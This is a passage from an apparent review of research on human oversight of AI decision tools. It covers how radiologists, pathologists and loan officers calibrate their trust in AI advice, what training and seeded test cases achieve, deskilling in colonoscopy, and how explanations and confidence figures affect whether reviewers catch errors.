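Self-knowledge may explain some of what experience does not. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measure it separately from ability:

ability = share of answers that are right

calibration = −|average confidence − share of answers that are right|

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time but feels 95% sure on average has a calibration of −15 percentage points. If the same reviewer felt 80% sure on average, the calibration would be zero, the best possible result.

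Caplin and colleagues asked 732 people recruited online to judge whether the people in photographs were over 21, and gave some of them an AI's estimate. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. This makes sense because overconfident people override a good system too often, and underconfident people defer to a bad one even when they know better.

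There is some evidence that this applies to professionals. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the chest X-ray data for all 227 eligible radiologists. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by 0.49 percentage points more with AI, nearly as much as the average improvement of 0.52 points. Less accurate radiologists also gained more after accounting for calibration. But neither link was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study, and the link with calibration also lost significance when calibration was measured more finely. Martin, who also co-wrote the photograph study, presents these as associations, so they don't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would help.

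A reviewer also needs more than good calibration on average. Someone who is right 80% of the time and feels 80% sure about every case is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help them decide which cases to override. Their confidence must rise with their chance of being right. Bad advice can break that link. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave misleading AI explanations to novice medical students and found that the students' confidence no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

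There is less evidence on whether knowing the system helps. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among those who had. Yu and colleagues found no reliable effect of familiarity with AI. Both studies asked about earlier use of such tools in general, and a doctor can use one tool for years without learning where a different one makes mistakes.

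### What makes an expert harder to mislead

An expert has often formed an opinion before reading the advice, so the advice has to displace that opinion. Experience is less useful when the reviewer sees the advice before forming an opinion. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's answer first, together with a language model's explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than among physicians who had to commit to a diagnosis first.

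Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice protects them from the machine's errors, but it also makes their own errors harder to correct. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways of delaying the advice when people compare faces. Delay reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected or never saw more of the correct advice, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

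Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more. A manager who sees a reviewer sign off cases confidently can't tell whether that confidence comes from the reviewer's own judgement or from agreement with the AI.

The effort of checking probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Some checks take an expert almost no effort. The false alarms in the aneurysm experiment included normal variations in blood vessels, such as a small widening where one artery leaves another. A specialist who has seen hundreds of these can dismiss the alarm at a glance, while a beginner has to work out what the shape is.

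There is no such shortcut for checking the percentage of tumour cells in an image. A pathologist can only make the estimate again, which produces another uncertain number. In their final answers, the pathologists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. This difference between the tasks may be why very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysms but pathology experts still moved towards wrong percentages. If so, "expert" is too broad a category for deciding who can safely review a system, because how easily a person is misled may depend on which output they are checking.

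### Why experts reject correct advice

Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment chose a different category in about 18% of cases when the AI suggested the correct one. *Calibrating Reliance*, which tested more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, found that ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than trusting bad advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) also found that ignoring good advice was more damaging, in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Outside medicine, experienced tutors in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) sometimes rejected correct teaching suggestions that novices accepted.

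The prior judgement that protects experts from bad advice can also lead them to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Correct and wrong contradictions look much alike to an expert, because in both cases the expert has looked at the evidence and reached a view before learning that a machine disagrees.

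Experts may also be bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own judgment. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the chest X-ray data, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. But the radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so a misleading shadow can lead both to the same error. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

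Some of the resistance to AI advice is a reaction to the AI label. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice written by human experts, but told them that some of it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI. If that attitude persists, an organisation can't assume that senior staff who often override AI advice are finding errors.

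However, reviewers are sometimes right to reject AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used records from real practice, where radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it called clear but only 84% of those it flagged. Agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists were being stubborn or the system raised many false alarms that they rightly dismissed.

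### When the system is more accurate than the expert

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often a doctor who is right in 80% of cases could tell right from wrong outputs of a system that is right in 90%. The less accurate party can still be useful, provided that the two make different mistakes. Suppose their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases:

| | Doctor alone would be right | Doctor alone would be wrong |
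|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor knows the right answer in 80 of the system's 100 errors, so accuracy would reach 98% if the right answer prevailed whenever either of them had it. But the doctor is wrong in another 180 cases where the system is right, so a doctor who always insists on their own view will lower accuracy to 80%. To improve on the system, the doctor has to tell the 80 cases from the 180 well enough to fix more errors than they introduce.

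The doctor's and the system's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a blurred scan is hard for both. If the doctor working alone would be right in only 40 of the 100 cases the system gets wrong, review could correct at most those 40, half as many as if the errors were independent. It is also harder to stick to the right answer when the screen shows a wrong one than to reach it alone.

The mammogram figures suggest how hard this is. The very experienced readers gave the right category in 45.5% of cases where the advice was wrong, and rejected the advice in 17.7% of cases where it was right. Under the rule that review helps only if *c*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, they would improve on the system only if it erred in more than about 28% of cases, and the simulated system erred in 30%. Copying every suggestion on those 40 mammograms would have given 70% accuracy, while the very experienced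 readers were right in about 71% of cases and the inexperienced in 62%. If the system erred in 5% of cases, readers who behaved like the very experienced group would fix about 23 errors per 1,000 mammograms and introduce about 168.

That last figure is probably too pessimistic. Readers might come to trust a better system more, and some of the "errors" would be one-step differences on a scale. But the problem also appears in other studies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants overrode 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

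The case for expert review of a strong system therefore has to rest on particular errors that the expert is well placed to see, rather than on the expert's general accuracy. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that, in the skin-disease experiment, AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, while humans did better when an image contained atypical features or irrelevant objects. Knowing the patient's context improved the chest radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not always do so. An override based on a fact the system never received, such as the homelessness missing from the Polish questionnaire, is much more promising than one based on a feeling that the score looks wrong.

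There is no general figure for the share of a system's errors that experts can recognise, so an organisation has to measure it for its own reviewers and tool. Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to a system on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. A realistic sample works for measuring the average benefit, but it usually contains too few errors to show how well a reviewer resists wrong advice. If the system errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer would have to read 500 cases to meet about ten errors. A test of resistance therefore needs extra cases that the system is known to have got wrong, mixed with enough correct ones to identify reviewers who reject everything.

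## What training helps reviewers, and how do they keep their skill?

The AI Act will require deployers to train their overseers, but it doesn't specify what the training should cover. Regulators and professional bodies broadly agree on what a course should contain, but there is much less evidence that trained reviewers catch more of a system's errors than untrained ones. Practice on cases the system gets wrong looks like the most useful part of a course. Reviewers may also lose skill as a system takes over work they used to do, though the results of colonoscopy studies conflict.

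### What a course can contain

The EDPS recommends that training cover at least:

- how the system works, and what it can and cannot do;
- examples of its failures, and how to respond to the common ones;
- the procedure for approving or rejecting an output;
- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control;
- the purpose of the review, including which kind of error does more harm;
- criteria for a good decision where no answer is objectively right.

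It also wants courses to suit people with different levels of expertise.

Nobody has established how much a reviewer needs to know about the inner workings of a system. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement from Europe's society for doctors who examine the gut with cameras, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues suggest that practice with a particular tool may matter more than theory. In the society's vote, 99% agreed that courses should include practical training with approved systems. Both points are expert opinion, because Mori and colleagues found too few suitable studies to grade the evidence.

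The procedure can require reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, which made doctors less deferential in the skin-disease experiment.

On training with the tools of control, the EDPS cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, killing all 228 people on board. The EDPS blames the crash partly on the pilots' reliance on automation they did not understand well enough. The crash shows why overseers should practise taking over before an emergency, though a single accident can't show how much difference better training would have made.

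Explaining the purpose of the review may achieve little if the employer rewards something else. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Practising on the system's failures

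The EDPS also states that experiencing system failures during training can reduce automation bias. It relies on research by Bahner and colleagues (2008) into diagnostic aids for process control, which means running industrial plant. Those aids differ greatly from a credit score or a language model, but the reason for using the method is much the same. Errors are rare, so in ordinary practice people mostly learn that the system is right. If a system errs in 2% of cases, a trainee who practises on 50 ordinary cases has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

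The EDPS does not say how large the improvement was, or whether trainees also began to reject more correct advice. Such over-rejection is a risk. Mori and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake disregard its later advice even when it is right.

This could cancel the benefit. The helpful reviewer in the earlier example corrects 40% of a system's 50 errors in 1,000 cases and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. Suppose training raises these figures to 60% and 2%.

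| | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| After training | 30 | 19 | 11 |

The reviewer now catches 50% more errors, but overall accuracy barely changes. If the system erred in only 2% of cases, the same training would make matters worse, raising the number of errors the reviewer adds from about 2 to about 8 per 1,000 cases.

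A good course would therefore mix failures with correct outputs and tell trainees how often the system makes mistakes. It would also teach specific error patterns, such as harmless artery widenings that a tool mistakes for aneurysms, so that trainees know what to check and have no reason to distrust the tool elsewhere.

### What general AI courses achieve

General courses in AI literacy are easier to buy than training built around one system's failures, but people who take them can still be misled by bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

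Doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose recommendations were error-free. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, it was 18.3 points.

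Those averages understate the harm per error because half of the cases contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors may have been even larger.

Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show that the course was useless. Untrained doctors might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 of its doctors had received AI training. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to take it or not, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice. Until someone does that, a deployer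 shouldn't treat a course certificate as proof that an overseer can catch errors.

Help at the moment of decision may achieve what a general course can't. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

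A course teaches doctors that language models make mistakes, while the traffic light shows them which answer to doubt. But the trial tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the gain. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all the models make the same mistake, the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

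A trained reviewer's skill may fade if the system does most of the work. This matters even if the system never breaks down, because a doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided is also less likely to notice one that the AI misses.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised concern that doctors could lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

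Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 27.6 years of experience on average, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, which is higher than 22.4% but no better than the doctors' own rate before they had the tool. If AI did weaken their unaided work, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

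There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also questions whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habit is possible.

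The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for fatigue and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. In a later reply to critics, three of the researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating".

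A change of habit could still harm patients. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

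Two longer studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the weaker ones showed no significant change.

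Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
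| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors had a statistically significant gain while using AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, though, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in finding small ones.

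Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI, and their performance did not decline. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill in Japan, and a heavier workload could explain the apparent loss in Poland. Together, the studies suggest that a rapid, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors, but they can't rule out a smaller or slower one.

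### Keeping skill up

An organisation first needs to know whether its reviewers are getting worse. Mori and colleagues recommend measuring performance before, during and after the introduction of AI, and considering whether to remove the AI if it does harm. Van de Sande and colleagues would measure work with and without AI separately, which is sensible because good results with AI can hide a decline in the doctor's own skill.

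This works better for a department than for an individual. If one doctor's true detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 820 unaided examinations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The busiest doctor in the Norwegian trial did 325 before AI was introduced.

Four methods might prevent a decline in skill. The time each takes depends on the job, so the table uses an imaginary reviewer who spends 1,000 hours a year checking 20,000 cases, at three minutes each.

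| Method | Extra time per year |
|---|---|
| Working without the system on 5% of cases, at two extra minutes each | 33 hours |
| Adding 400 seeded test cases | 20 hours |
| Requiring a minimum number of cases | None, if there is enough work |
| Recertifying with an annual test of 100 cases | 5 hours |

Van de Sande and colleagues propose *working without the system* to maintain skill. In colonoscopy this takes the doctor no extra time, since AI lengthens the inspection by 0.15 to 0.57 minutes, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026). But doctors may miss more adenomas without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that applied everywhere, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 they examined without AI. Studies of routine practice have often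 found a smaller benefit or none, so the true number may be much lower. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this risk to patients.

The Polish and Japanese doctors in effect already did this, since they did about half their examinations without AI. It did not prevent the fall in Poland, whatever its cause. Neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, so neither can show whether the unaided work protected anyone's skill. Unaided work probably needs feedback to help much, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

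*Seeded test cases* are cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into the normal queue, including some where the system's output is wrong. They extend failure training into everyday work, and the reviewer can learn the right answer immediately. Research on process control supports the principle but doesn't establish how often people need such cases. The organisation must remove each case before it affects a real person, and keep adding new kinds of failure so that reviewers don't just learn to recognise the old ones.

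*Minimum case volumes* cost little money, but they limit how many people can do the job. An office with 60,000 cases a year and a minimum of 20,000 each can keep only three reviewers qualified. Volume also counts for less if reviewers mostly approve what the system suggests. Each of the Polish doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so even extensive experience did not guarantee protection against the fall.

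Of the methods that take any time, *recertification* takes the least. But people may be more careful when they know they are being tested than on a busy afternoon, so a test is better at identifying reviewers who can no longer recognise errors than those who still can but have stopped looking for them.

Seeded cases look like the best use of an organisation's limited training time. A reviewer could work through all 400 seeded cases in the table in the 20 hours that the doctors in Pakistan spent on their AI course. If half of the cases contained errors, the reviewer would practise on 200 errors a year and learn the right answer to each. With a system that errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer would need 10,000 live cases to meet as many errors, and might never learn which ones they had missed.

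## What must reviewers be able to see?

Even well-trained reviewers can catch only errors that show up in the material they see. Explanations of the system's output are the most studied aid, but they mostly make people more likely to accept advice, without helping them spot wrong advice. The original documents, and facts the system never received, look more useful, although fewer experiments have tested them.

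### A wrong income entry

Suppose a loan applicant earns €3,900 a month and would repay €600 a month, but a clerk types the income as €1,900. The repayments now appear to take 32% of the applicant's income instead of 15%, and the model refuses the loan. A loan officer reviewing the refusal might see any of five things.

| What the officer sees | In this case | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
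| Raw inputs | A payslip for €3,900 | Yes, if the officer compares it with the entry |
| Features the model used | Income €1,900, repayments 32% of income | Only if the officer knows the real income |
| Explanation of the output | "Repayments too high for income" | It points to the right place but sounds like a good reason to refuse |
| Measure of uncertainty | 96% confidence in the refusal | No, and it discourages checking |
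| Facts the model never had | The applicant is a senior nurse working full time | Perhaps, because the income looks too low for the job |

The payslip and the features are most useful side by side. An income of €1,900 is plausible, so an officer who sees only the features has no reason to question it. With only the payslip, the officer may wonder why the model refused the loan but can't tell what went wrong.

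Other errors would show up elsewhere. A list of features could reveal that the model uses something it shouldn't, such as the applicant's postcode. An explanation could reveal that a recent change of address counted for far too much. Low confidence might flag an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. If the applicant had just signed a contract for a better job, every number on the screen could be correct and only a fact from outside the model would help. (Lenders call some facts of this kind soft information.)

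### Patient history and AI advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with an AI's predictions, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

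Agarwal and colleagues measured how far radiologists' probability estimates were from a reference provided by five chest specialists. Seeing the patient's history reduced that distance by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but not significantly closer to the reference. The comparison may favour the history a little, because the five specialists had read it too.

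AI advice had little effect on radiologists' performance on average because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the advice when the AI predicted a very low probability of a finding, and worse when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure before seeing it and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

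A patient's history can supply facts that are not in the image. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has a persistent cough helps the radiologist decide which. The AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen in the same X-ray, so the radiologist has to work out how much of the prediction is new.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combine the two with a formula based on odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

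ln(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × ln(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined them perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's evidence added to their own reading. The best fit to the radiologists' behaviour had *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, with the AI's evidence measured as if they had never seen the X-ray. This fit reflects the two errors described earlier, underweighting the AI and counting the shared evidence twice.

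For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, while the AI puts it at 30% because of the same shadow. Measured against the 10% starting point, the strength of the AI's evidence is ln[(0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9)], or 1.35. The radiologist's own log odds are −1.39. Then:

0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.87

This corresponds to a probability of about 30%. If the AI's figure contained nothing new, the radiologist should have stayed at 20%. Radiologists in the experiment made a similar error. On average, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised their probability estimates, although using both sources correctly would have lowered them.

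AI advice may also make the patient's history less useful. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists reading chest X-rays, reports that without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had most to add. With AI, this relationship reversed. Some loss of benefit from the history is rational, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to contribute, but the actual loss was about 2.6 times that amount. Radiologists worked just as actively but paid less attention to the history. Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable interaction between history and AI on average, possibly because the average includes many cases where the history hardly matters.

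### Explanations and wrong advice

Two older trials gave clinicians wrong advice with explanations. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. An expert panel had rated each drug from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best choice). On average, the clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and 0.262 with wrong advice and four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it.

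When Jacobs and colleagues compared the types of explanation, only the last of these scores was significantly below the score without advice. The differences between the types were not significant, so the trial doesn't prove that the list made wrong advice more harmful. But it shows that the list failed to protect the clinicians from it, even though the patient descriptions contained the facts they needed. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a poor choice for a patient whose description mentioned heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

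In the second trial, the explanations revealed the models' bias. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested AI models with deliberate biases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone, for patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Accurate AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians recover from the biased predictions.

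Such an explanation only helps a clinician notice that bone density is irrelevant. To benefit, the clinician must also conclude that the prediction is unreliable and then reach a diagnosis without it.

Newer studies show a similar pattern with other kinds of explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 lay people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and some also saw written explanations. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 experiment that compared "local" explanations, which highlight part of the patient's image, with "global" ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, saw a language model's answers with links to its sources, and then decided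 whether to change their own.

| Study | What changed | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No explanation → explanation | Acceptance rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | Rejection went from 40.0% to 37.7% |
| Applied Radiology | Global → local explanation | Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.8% | Accuracy went from 26.1% to 23.6% |
| Chanda and colleagues | No supporting source → supporting source | Physicians who were wrong adopted the advice in 34.0% → 76.9% of cases | Physicians who were right kept their answer in 92.0% → 34.8% of cases |

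The small falls in the first two rows may be due to chance. The fall in the third row is much larger, although it comes from only 48 decisions. Physicians who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The physicians' accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the sources weren't necessarily harmful overall. Relying on a supporting source was also reasonable. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources thought they supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the other questions. Physicians also judged the sources for themselves, so some may have seen support in a source because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a wrong answer is clearly hard to reject when it comes with a convincing source.

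### When explanations help

An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance on AI better than the presence of an explanation did. In the loan example, "repayments too high for income" helps a reviewer who can easily open the payslip, but otherwise it only makes the refusal more persuasive.

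Explanations can also help by exposing weaknesses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study in which people made better decisions about relying on an AI when they were shown where and why it might fail than when they were given general accounts of its reasoning. Another study, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. But the bone-density example shows that a visible flaw isn't always enough.

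*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on principle that doctors should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can question it and decide whether to change their own judgement. This could make them better doctors even if they rarely override the model. The EDPS includes the idea that explainable AI improves oversight in its list of "flawed assumptions", but it also recommends that systems explain their decisions. The two positions are compatible if an explanation is the starting point for a check that the reviewer has the documents and time to carry out.

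### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure is only informative if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 decisions a confidence of 95% and another 100 a confidence of 60%, it will get about 5 of the first group and 40 of the second wrong. A reviewer with time to check half the cases would see about 40 of the 45 errors by checking the second group, but only about 22 by checking 100 cases at random.

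*AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. If the model is overconfident and gets 20 of the first group wrong, a reviewer who trusts its figures will miss all 20. Even a calibrated model wouldn't help the reviewer choose which decisions to check if it gave all 200 the same 77.5% confidence.

Even good calibration may not reveal a data-entry mistake. If an applicant's income of €3,900 is entered as €1,900, a model can wrongly refuse the application with high confidence. An office that reviews only low-confidence cases would miss that refusal, so it should also check a random sample of high-confidence ones.

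Confidence figures affect which recommendations people accept, but they improve decisions less reliably. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but decided no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study, cautious wording lowered acceptance but did not raise accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which showing the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to its real reliability, but was not enough to improve joint decisions.

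More detail doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking individual words (strictly, the fragments of text the model works with) made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking each relation stated in the answer made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, which suggests that they relied on the marks instead of checking.

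A signal can look like confidence without containing any information. In the car-price experiment, participants who saw that the system's assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications agreed were more willing to accept its price, although the system was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change participants' decisions.

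Some results are better. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which AI with confidence figures improved diagnosis more than AI without them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports better decisions when a calibrated model's output was adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and risks. The traffic light in the earlier ChatGPT trial is also encouraging.

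The organisation could also use uncertainty to decide who handles a case. The chest radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and did worse when these were in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases are best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. That conclusion depends on how these radiologists combined evidence, and it would change if training could correct their mistakes. Where the law requires a person to review every decision, the organisation could still withhold uncertain predictions until the reviewer has reached a judgement.

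### Judging before or after seeing the output

In the skin-disease and face-matching experiments, people who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to copy it. But committing first doesn't teach reviewers how to combine their own judgement with the AI's. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered alone before seeing the model's answer, and many still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues found double counting among 68 radiologists who judged each X-ray both with and without AI, including 35 who always judged it without AI first.

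Showing reviewers the AI's explanation as a separate last step may help little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

The time added by judging first depends on how much work the reviewer would otherwise skip. The chest radiologists took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and AI advice made them about 4% slower, or roughly seven seconds. They examined the X-ray with or without the advice, so judging first would not add that work. A loan officer, however, might skip the file after seeing the model's reasons. If reading the file takes five minutes, judging first would then add about 83 hours per 1,000 cases. A lender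 could reserve the method for large loans and a random sample of the rest.

Showing reviewers the facts before they judge a case seems less risky than showing them the AI's conclusion. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a proposal in which the AI first gathers the patient's background from health records and the radiologist then interprets the scan. The AI could still leave out something important, but it wouldn't suggest a diagnosis before the radiologist had looked at the scan.

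Similarly, a loan officer would first see the payslip, the income entry and any letter from the applicant, then record a provisional decision, and only then see the score and its explanation. This order follows from the evidence on crowding out and deference, but the studies here didn't test the full sequence. Breast-screening programmes must also decide whether the person who settles disagreements sees the AI's marks.

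### How radiologists dealt with unexplained results

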